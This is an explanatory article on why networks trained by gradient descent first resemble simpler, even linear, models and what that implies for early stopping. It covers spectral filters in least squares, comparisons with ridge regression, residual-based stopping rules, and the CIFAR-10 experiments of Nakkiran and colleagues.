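# Incremental learning in gradient descent: why early models resemble linear ones, and what that means for early stopping

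## Gradient descent, complexity and the order of learning

Engineers train almost all neural networks with gradient descent. It starts from random settings of the network's adjustable numbers and changes them in many small steps, each meant to lower the network's error on a set of examples. The network tends to fit some components of a function before others, usually the simpler ones first, which is called incremental learning. As a result, a network early in training often makes predictions similar to those of a far simpler model, even a linear one. This order matters for deciding when to stop training, because a large network that trains for long enough can fit the mistakes in its examples as well as the pattern behind them.

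### Models, losses and gradient descent

A model is a function f(x; w) that turns an input x into a prediction, and the weights w are the adjustable numbers that determine the function. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) uses the example of a shopper who wants to tell good mangoes from bad by colour and softness. Each mango is a point in a square, and a linear classifier is a straight line across that square, with "good" on one side and "bad" on the other. It computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and predicts "good" when the sum is positive. For an image with thousands of pixel values, the formula has the same form and the boundary is still flat.

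A neural network can bend the boundary. In its smallest useful form it computes

f(x) = v₁·max(0, u₁·x + b₁) + v₂·max(0, u₂·x + b₂) + …

with one term for each hidden unit. A unit of this type (a ReLU) outputs zero on one side of a threshold and rises in a straight line on the other, so each unit adds one kink to the function. Deep networks feed the outputs of one layer of units into the next. Convolutional networks, common for images, apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture.

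The loss is a single number for how badly the predictions miss the labels, which are the correct answers supplied with the examples. Squared loss averages (f(x) − y)² over the training examples, where y is the label. Classifiers more often use cross-entropy, which grows large when the model assigns a low probability to the right class. The gradient ∇L(w) collects the slopes of the loss with respect to every weight, and one step of gradient descent is

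w ← w − η∇L(w),

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the slopes from a small random batch of examples at each step. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch.

Theorists often shrink the steps towards zero, which turns the update rule into a differential equation called gradient flow, dw/dt = −∇L(w). Training time t is then continuous, and for some models theorists can solve for the whole path of the weights. The weights stop moving wherever the gradient is zero, but such a point need not be a local minimum. At a saddle point, the gradient is zero but the loss still decreases in some direction, and training can stay nearby for a long time.

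Training error is the share of training examples the model gets wrong. Test error is the share it gets wrong among new examples from the same source, which is what matters to anyone who wants to use the model.

### Why a large network can fit random labels

Classical learning theory connects training error and test error through capacity, which is roughly how flexibly a class of models can fit arbitrary labels. Straight lines have less capacity than quadratic curves. As Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, a general guarantee that training error will track test error exists exactly when capacity is finite, and the guarantee tightens as capacity shrinks.

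No useful version of that guarantee covers modern networks, which are overparameterised, meaning they have more weights than training examples. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images. A convolutional network with about 1.65 million weights reached 100% accuracy on the randomly labelled training set and 9.78% on the test set, about what guessing achieves. When trained on the true labels without any of the usual measures against overfitting, the same network also reached 100% on the training set, but 85.75% on the test set. On ImageNet, which has over a million images and a thousand classes, a larger network fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

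This is possible when a model has enough weights for the number of examples. Fitting a linear model with d weights to n examples means solving n equations in d unknowns. If d is at least n and no example is a linear combination of the others, a solution exists for any labels. For networks, Zhang and colleagues proved that 2n + d weights in two layers are enough to fit n distinct examples with d inputs each. Their construction projects the examples onto a line so that no two coincide, then places the threshold of one hidden unit just before each point. Only the first unit is active at the first point, so its output weight can be set to match the first label. The first two units are active at the second point, and the second unit's output weight can be set to correct the remaining error. Each later point activates one more unit, whose output weight can be set to fit that point's label, whether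 or not the labels are meaningful.

A network interpolates when it fits every training label exactly, including the wrong ones. An overparameterised network can do this with a great many different settings of its weights, some with low test error and some with very high test error. All of these settings fit the training data equally well, so the training method and the starting weights determine which one the network reaches. This is the reason to study how the weights change during training as well as their final values.

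### Directions, eigenvalues and singular values

Much of the theory concerns directions along which the data vary a lot or a little. If we plot people's heights against their arm spans, both measured from the average, the points form a stretched cloud, because tall people mostly have long arms. The cloud's long axis corresponds to overall size, and its short axis to having long arms for one's height. These axes are the eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix, and each one's eigenvalue is the variance of the points along it. A cloud three times as long as it is wide has eigenvalues in the ratio nine to one.

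A matrix that turns inputs into outputs stretches a round cloud of inputs into an elliptical cloud of outputs. The singular values are the stretch factors along the axes of the ellipse. Each singular value belongs to an input direction and the output direction that the matrix maps it to, and this pair of directions is called a mode. The rank is the number of singular values above zero, so a matrix of rank one maps every input onto a single line.

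Gradient descent moves fastest along the directions in which the data vary most, because an error there changes the loss most. For linear regression, a formula gives the fraction of each direction that training has fitted by time t. This fraction, between 0 and 1, is called the spectral filter.

### Early stopping in practice

Early stopping means ending training before the training loss reaches its minimum. Whoever trains the model sets aside some labelled examples as a validation set, never uses them to adjust the weights, and periodically measures the model's error on them. In the textbook picture, this validation error falls, then rises again as the network begins to fit chance patterns in the training set, and training is stopped where the validation error is lowest.

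Real validation-error curves can have many local minima. Prechelt's *Early Stopping* shows one, from a small network on a glass-classification task, with 16 local minima before severe overfitting began at about epoch 400. The best stopping point was epoch 205. Training to epoch 400 took about seven times as long as stopping shortly after the first deep dip at epoch 45, and improved the validation error by 1.1%. Over 1,296 training runs, slower stopping rules improved generalisation by about 4% on average but took about four times as long, so early stopping was, and still is, partly a way to save computing time.

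The common early-stopping rule today, called patience, ends training when the validation score has not improved for T epochs in a row, and the engineer keeps the best checkpoint (saved copy of the weights) up to then. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, compared this rule, with T = 20, against finishing the run and then choosing a checkpoint. They measured how far the chosen checkpoint's test score fell below the best test score in the full run. On 26 tabular datasets, with cross-entropy training and test scores measured by macro-F1, which counts every class equally, the 95th-percentile shortfall was 17% when the run finished and 43% under the patience rule. The same validation score picked the checkpoint in both cases, so the difference arose because the patience rule ended training before better checkpoints appeared. Twenty epochs is a short wait in runs of up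 to 20,000, and a longer one might have narrowed the difference. No validation score in the study worked best everywhere.

A rule designed to decide when to stop training can also stop it too soon. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026), one such rule stopped training when a measure of complexity peaked, which lowered test accuracy on clean data by 1.9 percentage points.

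### Six meanings of "simple"

Researchers who report that networks learn simple things first have at least six different things in mind:

- linear: the prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs;
- low frequency: the prediction changes slowly as the input changes;
- low rank: the map from inputs to outputs has few modes;
- few units: a narrower network of the same type could compute the same function;
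- low-order statistics: the prediction draws on averages and covariances of the inputs, not on finer patterns;
- shared by many examples: the pattern holds across much of the training set, not just for one image or sentence.

Some of these coincide in particular models. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, count effective units. This count is the rank in a linear network, the number of kinks in a ReLU network, and the number of attention heads in an attention model, the type behind today's language models. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) describes the low-rank version, in which a two-layer linear network that starts from small weights learns its modes one by one, largest singular value first, so the rank of its solution increases.

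In general, though, a function can be simple in one of these senses and complex in another. The map that copies a hundred inputs to a hundred outputs is linear but has full rank. A single ReLU unit is the smallest possible network but is not linear. The function sin(αx) has one adjustable parameter, but a large α can make it oscillate arbitrarily fast, and Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that this family of functions has infinite capacity. Even frequency depends on what it is measured against. *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics* (2026) interprets recent evidence as favouring smoothness measured relative to the data rather than against a fixed set of waves.

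*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) refers to "several inequivalent notions of simplicity" in the literature. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare two of them, low frequency and low-order statistics. They find that neither is a straightforward generalisation of the other, since frequency describes the learned function and low-order statistics describe the data. They suggest that the two might be reconciled if networks learn whatever patterns occur most often, because many frequent patterns in natural data may also happen to be smooth and low-order. This guess is reasonable but not yet established. A result about one meaning of "simple" does not carry over to another without a separate argument.

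### Three claims about early learning

Three claims about incremental learning are easy to confuse. The ordering claim is that the network learns simple structure first. The retention claim is that it keeps this structure while fitting more complex structure later. The stopping claim is that stopping training early therefore gives better predictions.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, make both the ordering and retention claims, based on experiments in which a linear model accounted for nearly all of a network's early performance. They illustrate both claims with points in a disc, divided by a wavy curve, with 10% of the labels wrong. The network's boundary is almost straight at first, then follows the curve, and finally also bends around the wrong labels while keeping its wavy shape. They did not use early stopping.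 They used retention to help explain why networks predict well even after fitting all the training data. To that extent, retention weakens the case for early stopping, because there is less reason to stop if the useful structure survives further training.

The stopping claim also requires that whatever the network learns late does harm. This can fail, for example, when a linear model is trained on points with variance 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and every label is exactly x₁ + x₂. Training is by gradient flow from zero weights, on half the mean squared error. Each weight should end at 1, and its remaining gap decays at a rate equal to the variance along its axis, so the gaps at time t are e^(−9t) and e^(−t). When the first weight has covered 99% of the distance, the second has covered only 40%, so the ordering claim holds. By then the mean squared error on new points has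 fallen from 10 to about 0.36, and it keeps falling towards zero as training continues. Stopping early at any point therefore makes the predictions worse, because the component learned slowly is part of the true relationship between inputs and labels.

Simplicity alone does not guarantee accuracy either. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that links the simplicity of an individual model, as opposed to a class of models, to good prediction. Zhang and colleagues fitted handwritten digits exactly with a linear method that selects the solution with the smallest weights, a common proxy for simplicity. Preparing the images differently raised the size of that solution from about 220 to 390 but cut the test error from 1.2% to 0.6%. Their evidence on early stopping was also mixed. Without regularisation, the best test accuracy during an ImageNet run was 63.2%, compared with 59.8% at the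 end, while on CIFAR-10 they saw no potential gain from stopping early.

The claim that early stopping helps should be safest when some labels are wrong, because what the network learns late is then worthless. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, tested this by training networks to tell cats from dogs while a fifth of the training images were cars with random labels. Smaller and shallower networks eventually got worse at telling cats from dogs as they memorised the cars. But the larger, deeper convolutional networks had memorised every car by the time they reached their best test results.

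## Least-squares regression, where stopping time sets complexity exactly

The spectral filter of linear regression has a short formula, so we can calculate the effect of stopping at any given time. The model is linear throughout training, so simplicity needs a different definition here. A fit is simple if it relies on few directions of the data, those along which the inputs vary most.

### The spectral filter

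Put the n training inputs into the rows of a matrix X and their labels into a vector y. With the loss (1/2n)‖y − Xw‖², gradient flow from zero weights follows

dw/dt = Xᵀ(y − Xw)/n.

In this form every weight affects the others, since changing one of them alters the errors that drive the rest. The eigenvectors of XᵀX/n, which is the covariance matrix when the inputs average to zero, separate them. Take one eigenvector with eigenvalue s. Let a(t) be the component of w along it, and let â be the same component of the full least-squares solution. Then

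da/dt = s(â − a), which gives a(t) = (1 − e^(−st))·â.

The factor 1 − e^(−st), called the spectral filter, depends only on the eigenvalue s and the time t. The labels determine the final value â. A coefficient covers 95% of the distance to â by t = 3/s, so halving the variance along its direction doubles the time this takes. If s = 0, the coefficient stays at zero. With a finite step size η, the filter after k steps is 1 − (1 − ηs)^k, which is close to 1 − e^(−st) with t = ηk when ηs is small.

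Ridge regression restrains a linear model more explicitly, by penalising large weights. It minimises (1/n)‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖². Its solution also multiplies each â by a filter, s/(s + λ), which is roughly the same as gradient flow's filter when λ = 1/t. When st = 0.1, gradient flow has fitted 0.095 of the direction and ridge 0.091. When st = 1 the shares are 0.63 and 0.50, and when st = 10 they are 1.00 and 0.91.

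Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) showed in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* that the weights at time t exactly minimise a ridge-like objective in which each direction has its own λ. For a direction with eigenvalue s, λ is s/(e^(st) − 1). At t = 3, a direction with eigenvalue 0.01 has a λ of 0.33, the same as in the matching ridge regression. A direction with eigenvalue 1 has a λ of only 0.05, so early stopping barely penalises it.

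Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, recovered this kind of quadratic penalty from the weights alone. When training stops early, the gradient of the loss is not yet zero. If the stopped weights minimise the loss plus some penalty, the gradient of the penalty must cancel the gradient of the loss. For least squares, fitting a penalty to satisfy this condition gave the form that theory predicts. The same procedure applies to networks for which nobody has derived a formula for the penalty.

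The effective degrees of freedom are the sum of the filter values over all directions. Ordinary least squares with ten independent weights has ten filters equal to 1, so it has ten degrees of freedom. The sum also measures how closely the predictions follow the labels. If we raise each training label by one unit in turn and record how much the prediction for that example changes, the changes add up to the effective degrees of freedom. The total is zero at t = 0 and rises smoothly towards the rank of X. A model with a thousand weights can therefore have seven degrees of freedom at one moment and seventy later, even though it uses all its weights throughout.

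### When stopping early wins

Suppose the labels are a linear function of the inputs plus noise of variance σ², and let β be the true coefficient along a direction with eigenvalue s. For new inputs with the same covariance as the training inputs, that direction adds on average

s·β²·e^(−2st) + (σ²/n)·(1 − e^(−st))²

to the prediction error, over and above the noise that no model can predict. The first term is signal that training has not yet fitted, and it falls with time. The second is noise that training has already fitted, and it rises. Statisticians call the two terms squared bias and variance.

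The table uses an example with 100 training examples, noise of variance 1, and two directions whose eigenvalues are 1 and 0.01. It compares two stopping times with training to the end, for two sets of true coefficients. The coefficients are (1, 0) in the first case, so the weak direction doesn't affect the labels, and (1, 3) in the second.

| Stopping time | Share fitted, strong direction | Share fitted, weak direction | Effective degrees of freedom | Excess error, truth (1, 0) | Excess error, truth (1, 3) |
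|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 3 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.012 | 0.096 |
| t = 300 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.95 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| to the end | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

With coefficients (1, 0), stopping at t = 3 removes about two fifths of the excess error, because nearly everything the model learns afterwards is noise. With (1, 3), stopping at the same time multiplies the error by five. The two cases have the same inputs, noise and order of learning, and differ only in where the signal lies. The two stopping times give equal error when the second coefficient is about 0.9.

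Fully fitting a direction replaces an error of sβ² with an error of σ²/n, so it lowers the total error when sβ² is larger than σ²/n. Here σ²/n is 0.01, and a weak direction with coefficient 3 has an sβ² of 0.09, so it is worth fitting. If each direction could have its own stopping time, the ideal share to fit would be sβ²/(sβ² + σ²/n). Early stopping uses one stopping time for all directions and always fits the high-variance ones first, so it works well when the signal lies in the strong directions and the weak ones hold mostly noise. More data lowers σ²/n and makes the best stopping time later. Without noise, as in the earlier example with variances 9 and 1, every direction that carries signal is worth fitting fully.

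When there is noise, some finite stopping time always gives a lower error in this model than training to the end, though the gain may be very small. This is because leaving a small part of a direction unfitted adds less error from lost signal than it removes from noise. With coefficients (1, 0), the best time is about t = 4.6 and halves the error, to 0.0099. With (1, 3), it is about t = 230 and lowers the error by 5%, from 0.020 to 0.019. Stopping at t = 3 in the second case, out of a general belief that simpler models are better, would give a much higher error than never stopping.

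### Stopping rules for kernel regression

In the 1970s, applied mathematicians were already stopping iterative solvers early to keep noise out of their solutions. Much of the later theory concerns kernel regression, which is linear regression on a large, possibly infinite, set of features computed from each input. The kernel is a function that measures the similarity of two inputs, and the eigenvalues of the matrix of similarities between training inputs, divided by n, take the place of s. A very wide neural network trains almost like kernel regression with the neural tangent kernel.

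In *On Early Stopping in Gradient Descent Learning* (2007), Yao, Rosasco and Caponnetto studied gradient descent for kernel regression with step sizes that shrink over time. They derived a stopping rule by balancing unfitted signal against fitted noise, and proved error bounds that hold with high probability. In some settings they obtained better rates than those available for ridge regression, which suggested that early stopping might do more than imitate ridge. The comparison was inconclusive because it was between upper bounds, and ridge might have performed better than its best-known bound.

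A stopping rule is of practical use only if someone can compute it from the data. Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2013), in *Early stopping and non-parametric regression*, gave one that needs the kernel eigenvalues and the noise variance but no held-out examples. After some rearrangement, it ends training just before

(σ²/n)·Σ min(1, ts) exceeds 1/(4e²t),

where the sum runs over the eigenvalues s. Each term min(1, ts) is within a factor of two of the filter value, so the left side is roughly the effective degrees of freedom times σ²/n, a ceiling on the fitted noise. The right side is proportional to a ceiling on the unfitted signal.

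That second ceiling depends on the proof's assumption that the true function has a norm of at most 1 in the kernel's function space. For a plain linear model, the squared norm is the sum of the squared coefficients, so a direction with eigenvalue s can hold a signal of at most s. This is a mathematical form of the requirement that the signal lie in the strong directions. In the two-direction example, the rule stops at about t = 3.3 whatever the true coefficients are, because it uses the labels only to estimate σ². The error is 0.011 with coefficients (1, 0), which satisfy the assumption, and 0.095 with (1, 3), whose squared norm of 10 violates it. Raskutti and colleagues considered it unclear how well the rule would work when the assumption is wrong.

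When the assumption holds, the rule is minimax-optimal for several families of kernels, meaning that no method has a smaller worst-case error over the functions considered, up to a constant factor. The error is of order σ²m/n for a kernel with m non-zero eigenvalues, as in ordinary regression with m weights, and of order (σ²/n)^(2/3) for functions on an interval with a square-integrable slope. The proof also gives a lower bound, from fitted noise alone, on the error after the stopping time.

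In simulations, Raskutti and colleagues used a V-shaped function, noise of variance 1 and up to 300 examples. With 100 examples, the error reached its minimum by about the 20th step and then rose. They compared their rule with two alternatives over 10,000 random draws of the noise. One held out half the data and stopped when the error on that half first rose. The other stopped when Stein's unbiased risk estimate first rose. This estimate adds a penalty for effective degrees of freedom to the training error. With more than 50 examples, their rule had the lowest error of the three. This was a fair test under favorable conditions, since the V-shaped function satisfied the rule's assumption. The hold-out method needs neither the assumption nor the noise variance, but it trains on only half the data.

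### Early stopping against ridge regression

The same balance that gave Raskutti and colleagues their stopping time also gives a good ridge penalty, with the same type of error bound. Ali and colleagues compared the two methods directly by setting λ = 1/t. With x = st, the unfitted share is e^(−x) under gradient flow and 1/(1 + x) under ridge, and the first is never larger. The fitted share is 1 − e^(−x) under gradient flow and x/(1 + x) under ridge, and the first is at most 1.2985 times the second. Errors involve the squares of these shares, so in every direction gradient flow leaves no more signal unfitted than ridge and fits at most 1.2985², or 1.69, times as much noise. Summed over all directions, its error is therefore at most 1.69 times that of ridge at every stopping time, with no assumption about the inputs.

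For fixed true coefficients, this proof covers errors in the weights and at the training inputs. For new inputs, whose covariance differs from that of the sample, Ali and colleagues could prove the bound only on average over true coefficients with no preferred direction. Under the same averaging, when both methods use their best settings, the error of gradient flow is between 1 and 1.22 times that of ridge. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 weights, the minimum error of gradient flow was 1.0036 times that of ridge.

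The averaging favours ridge, however. If the true coefficients are equally likely to point in any direction, well-tuned ridge has the lowest average error of any linear method, so early stopping can at best tie with it. Early stopping can do better when the signal lies mostly in the strong directions. As s grows, ridge's unfitted share shrinks slowly, roughly as λ/s, while that of gradient flow shrinks exponentially. In the two-direction example, gradient flow has fitted 99% of the strong direction and 4.5% of the weak one at t = 4.6. To fit 99% of the strong direction, ridge needs λ = 1/99, at which it fits 50% of the weak one. With true coefficients (1, 0), the lowest error that ridge can reach is 0.0109, compared with 0.0099 for early stopping.

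Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, proved that this advantage is general and can grow with the amount of data. When the labels are a linear function of the inputs plus noise, then for every ridge penalty, some stopping time gives gradient descent an error on new inputs within a constant factor of ridge's. The reverse is false, because on some problems ridge's error shrinks more slowly than gradient descent's as the amount of data grows, even with the best penalty. The result needs stronger assumptions than that of Ali and colleagues, including that the rescaled input components are independent and rarely extreme and that the signal-to-noise ratio is limited, and its constant can exceed 1.69.

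The gap is clearest when the eigenvalues fall as a power of their rank, as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. Wu and colleagues use a number r for how strongly the signal is concentrated in the leading directions. Up to r = 1, early stopping and ridge both reach the best possible rate. Above that, the rate for early stopping keeps improving, while ridge stays at its rate for r = 1, which statisticians call saturation. With these eigenvalues and r = 2, the worst-case error falls as n^(−8/9) for early stopping and no faster than n^(−4/5) for ridge. To cut the error tenfold, early stopping needs about 13 times as much data and ridge about 18 times. The result confirms what Yao and colleagues inferred from upper bounds in 2007.

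Wu and colleagues also constructed problems on which a single pass of stochastic gradient descent does much better than full gradient descent stopped at any time. All the signal lies in one direction, with variance n^(−0.9), and at least n² − 1 other directions each have a tiny variance. Each of these other directions is negligible alone, but together they give each example a component that hardly any other example shares, and full gradient descent fits part of each label through it. The effect resembles a ridge penalty of about 1/n that remains however long training lasts. Full gradient descent's error then falls no faster than n^(−0.2), even if the labels contain no noise, while one pass of stochastic gradient descent achieves an error of order (log n)/n. When the eigenvalues fall quickly and without large gaps, the error of well-stopped gradient descent is at most a constant factor larger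 than that of the single pass.

All these comparisons rest on explicit formulas for the weights, which exist for squared loss but rarely for other losses. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (Paik, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives a coarser link between early stopping and ridge for any convex, smooth loss, including the cross-entropy of a linear classifier. Suppose gradient descent starts from zero and stops at weights w after T steps of size η, and let λ = 1/(ηT). Then the training loss at w plus (λ/4)‖w‖² lies between the minimum of the ridge objective with penalty λ/4 and the minimum with penalty λ. This result does not show which method has lower test error. The ranking from regression does not always carry over, since tuned ridge beats early stopping in one classification model.

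### Choosing the stopping time from the residual

The theorems show that a good stopping time exists, and finding it takes information about the noise or the signal. The discrepancy principle, which goes back to Morozov, uses the size of the training error. If the model had exactly the true weights, its training residuals y − Xw would be the noise itself, with a mean square of about σ². Once the residuals are smaller than that, the model must have fitted some noise. The principle is therefore to stop as soon as

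‖y − Xw‖ ≤ C·√n·δ,

where δ is the noise level, the root mean square of the noise, and C is a safety factor, usually slightly above 1.

The stopping time under this rule depends on where the signal is, unlike under a rule based on eigenvalues alone. In the two-direction example, the expected mean squared residual falls to 1 at about t = 2.3 when the true coefficients are (1, 0), and at about t = 80 when they are (1, 3). The excess errors at those times are 0.018 and 0.031. Neither is close to the best achievable, but the second is a third of the error at t = 3. Results from a real sample of 100 examples would be more erratic. With Gaussian noise, the mean square of the noise varies between samples with a standard deviation of 0.14, which is more than the 0.09 of signal in the weak direction.

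*Early stopping and polynomial smoothing in regression with reproducing kernels* (Averyanov, 2020) proved that a stopping rule of this kind is minimax-optimal for kernel gradient descent, for both finite-rank kernels and classes of smooth functions. The rule needs no validation set, and in simulations it performed comparably to cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out different parts of the data.

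Those guarantees are for full gradient descent, whose residual shrinks smoothly. In stochastic gradient descent with one example per step, the residual fluctuates, and an unlucky run might stop far too late. Jahn, Pillaud-Vivien and Schertzer (2026) proved in *Minimax-Optimal Early Stopping for SGD via the Discrepancy Principle* that the rule still works with a constant step size. The expected squared error of the weights at the stopping time is of the best possible order in the noise level, provided that the step size is small enough and the data have an eigenvalue at the relevant scale. The expected number of steps is of the same order as for someone who knew in advance how the signal was distributed, although the rule requires only δ.

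The theorem has two conditions that matter in practice. First, the safety factor must exceed 1/(1 − ν), where ν grows with the step size and cannot be more than 1/4. If each direction is spread evenly over the examples, ν is half the step size times the average squared length of an input. Random sampling keeps the residual above the true noise level, so the residual may never fall to a threshold set too close to that level. Second, the signal can favour the leading directions only up to a limit. In earlier experiments by Jahn and colleagues, accuracy dropped when a signal went well past that limit, even though such signals suit full gradient descent best.

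Checking the rule also takes computation, because the residual involves every training example. Jahn and colleagues update the residual after each step using a precomputed kernel matrix, and suggest checking the rule only once per epoch when the examples far outnumber the weights. Even so, on a standard test problem, stochastic gradient descent with this rule matched the accuracy of full gradient descent while reading 42 to 45 times fewer rows of data.

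Their latest experiments measured how large the safety factor must be. They simulated 4,096 examples with 256 directions, so about 94% of the noise was impossible to fit, and ran each setting 256 times. Whenever the step size and safety factor met the theorem's conditions, every run stopped. The median run took less than twice as many steps as full gradient descent with the same step size, and its error was at most 1% higher. With ν = 1/4 and a safety factor of 1.01, which would be acceptable for full gradient descent, 98% of the runs on data with slowly falling eigenvalues did not reach the threshold within the allotted steps.

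## The CIFAR-10 experiments that found a linear phase

Unlike the regression model, a neural network need not be linear at any point in training, so whether it resembles a linear model early on is a question for experiment. Nakkiran and colleagues, a group at Harvard, took it up in 2019 by tracking how much of a network's success a linear classifier could account for as training went on. (The conference version lists the same seven people in another order, so the work is also known as Kalimeris and colleagues.)

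### Measuring what a linear classifier explains

The Harvard group used information theory to build a measure of how much of a network's success is shared with a linear classifier. Comparing their accuracies isn't enough, because two models that are each right on 80% of images may be right on different images. Counting how often they agree isn't enough either, because two classifiers with 80% accuracy and independent errors still agree on 68% of images.

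Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. A label Y that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an entropy of 1 bit. Suppose a classifier's prediction F is right 80% of the time for both classes. Someone who has seen F is still uncertain about Y, but only by 0.722 bits. The difference is the mutual information between prediction and label,

I(F;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|F),

which here is 0.278 bits. It is zero for a classifier that guesses and 1 bit for a perfect one.

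Now let L be the prediction of a linear classifier. The conditional mutual information I(F;Y|L) is the amount that F still adds for someone who already knows L. Subtracting it leaves the part of F's information that L already supplies, which is the performance correlation:

μ(F;L) = I(F;Y) − I(F;Y|L).

Dividing μ by I(F;Y) gives the share of the network's success that the linear classifier explains.

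Suppose two classifiers, F and L, are each 80% accurate on balanced binary labels, so that each provides 0.278 bits of information about the label. If F copies L, then L explains all of F's information, a share of 1. If their errors are independent given the label, then out of 100 images they are both right on 64, both wrong on 4, and in disagreement on 32. They are right 94% of the time when they agree, and both labels are equally likely when they disagree, so together they provide 0.46 bits on average. L alone provides 0.278 of these, so F adds 0.182, and L explains the other 0.096 bits of F's information, a share of 0.34. Two accurate classifiers therefore explain part of each other's success even when their errors are independent, and any measured share has to be compared with that baseline.

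In the published NeurIPS reviews, one reviewer of Nakkiran and colleagues' paper doubted that the measure could support the claim. The reviewer suggested that the curve might look the same if the network began by getting right exactly the images that the linear classifier gets wrong. The curve would look different, because two classifiers with 80% accuracy that are never wrong on the same image have a performance correlation of −0.044 bits, well below the 0.096 bits for independent errors. The reviewer withdrew the objection after reading the group's reply.

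The same reviewer asked why the mutual information between the two predictions, I(F;L), could not be used instead. The published version responds with an example in which F is a noisy copy of L, repeating L's prediction on 75% of images and reversing it on the rest, chosen at random. Everything F gets right beyond chance then comes from L, and the performance correlation correctly gives a share of 1. I(F;L) is only 0.19 bits out of a possible 1, which wrongly suggests that the two predictions are barely related.

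### Four tasks and plain SGD

The group used four tasks with two classes each. The first was to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 in MNIST, a standard set of digit images. The next two used photographs from CIFAR-10. In "animals vs objects", the network had to separate birds, cats, dogs and horses from four kinds of vehicle. In "first five vs last five", it had to separate aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer from dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. This second split is arbitrary and separates cats from dogs and cars from trucks, so a linear classifier does little better than guessing. The last task was synthetic, with 100 random Gaussian numbers as inputs and the sign of w·x + sin(w′·x) as the label. The vectors w and w′ were at right angles, so the rule had a linear part and a separate sine-wave part.

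They trained a convolutional network on the images, with four convolutional layers of 32 filters and two fully connected layers of 2,000 units, and a two-layer ReLU network with 256 units per layer on the synthetic task. Both networks started from standard random weights and were trained using SGD with cross-entropy loss and no regularisation. The learning rate was small (0.001 for the convolutional network, 0.01 for the ReLU network) because small steps spread the early phase over more updates, which makes it easier to see. They repeated every run ten times and estimated the information measures on test images.

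For three of the tasks, the researchers trained the linear classifier on the labels as usual. The "first five vs last five" task has many linear classifiers of about equal accuracy, and a network could resemble any of them. For this task, they trained the network until it matched the best linear performance, then trained a linear classifier to reproduce the network's predictions at that step.

### The linear phase

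The first phase ends, by definition, at the step T₀ when the network's information about the label first equals that of the linear classifier. During this phase, the performance correlation closely followed the network's total information on all four tasks, so a linear classifier could account for most of the network's improvement. *What do deep networks learn and when do they learn it* (Theodosis, 2021), a set of lecture notes from a Harvard seminar, describes the two curves as separating only very near the point where the linear classifier can improve no further.

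The linear phase is surprising, because a network has access to both linear and non-linear patterns from the start, and one would expect it to learn some of each as it trains.

To check the baseline, the group replaced the linear classifier with a random one that was equally informative about the label but made errors unrelated to the network's. The shares explained at T₀ were as follows.

| Task | Best linear accuracy | Share explained by the linear classifier | Share explained by the random classifier |
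|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0–4 vs 5–9 | 87% | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10, animals vs objects | 75% | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10, first five vs last five | 58% | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| Synthetic wave | 80% | 0.74 | 0.27 |

The paper's main text, in both versions, gives 0.80 against 0.31 for first five vs last five, but the appendix gives those figures for animals vs objects and lists first five vs last five as 0.74 against 0.02. The appendix is almost certainly right. A random classifier with 58% accuracy should explain about 3% of the information in a network of equal accuracy, and a share of 0.31 would need an accuracy of nearly 80%. The same calculation gives 0.52 for MNIST, which matches the paper's figure. The conclusion holds either way, since both pairs show a linear classifier explaining far more than accuracy alone would.

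In the example with two 80% classifiers, a share of 0.80 means that both are wrong on about 13 images in 100 and they disagree on about 14, whereas independent classifiers would disagree on 32. On first five vs last five, where both classifiers are barely better than chance, a share of 0.74 leaves room for disagreement on about one image in five. The group's phrase "almost all" of the network's success therefore fits the early steps better than the end of the phase, when a fifth to a quarter of the network's information comes from elsewhere. The group also called the separation "relatively clean (though not perfect)".

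The four rows also differ in how strong their evidence is. MNIST has the smallest margin over the baseline, because any two classifiers that are 87% accurate must overlap a good deal. First five vs last five has the largest margin, but for that task the researchers fitted the linear classifier to the network's output. This could have failed, since a linear classifier can't imitate an arbitrary function, and they measured the overlap on images that weren't used to train either model. Still, it gave the linear classifier an advantage over the random one, which wasn't fitted to the network. Animals vs objects is probably the best evidence of the four, because the margin is wide and the linear classifier was trained without the network's output.

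### From linear classifiers to deeper networks

Nakkiran and colleagues conjectured that the linear phase is the first in a series, in which SGD learns increasingly complex functions and retains each one. They used the number of layers as a stand-in for complexity, but didn't claim to know the right measure.

The main network this time was an 18-layer ResNet, a network with shortcut connections between layers. It reached over 90% accuracy at telling the first five classes from the last five. The researchers trained simpler convolutional networks, with 2, 4 and 6 layers, to reproduce the ResNet's final predictions. They then measured how much of the ResNet's success each small network explained at earlier points in the ResNet's training. If the conjecture holds, the curve for each small network should follow the ResNet's total information up to a point and then flatten, with the two-layer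 network's curve flattening first.

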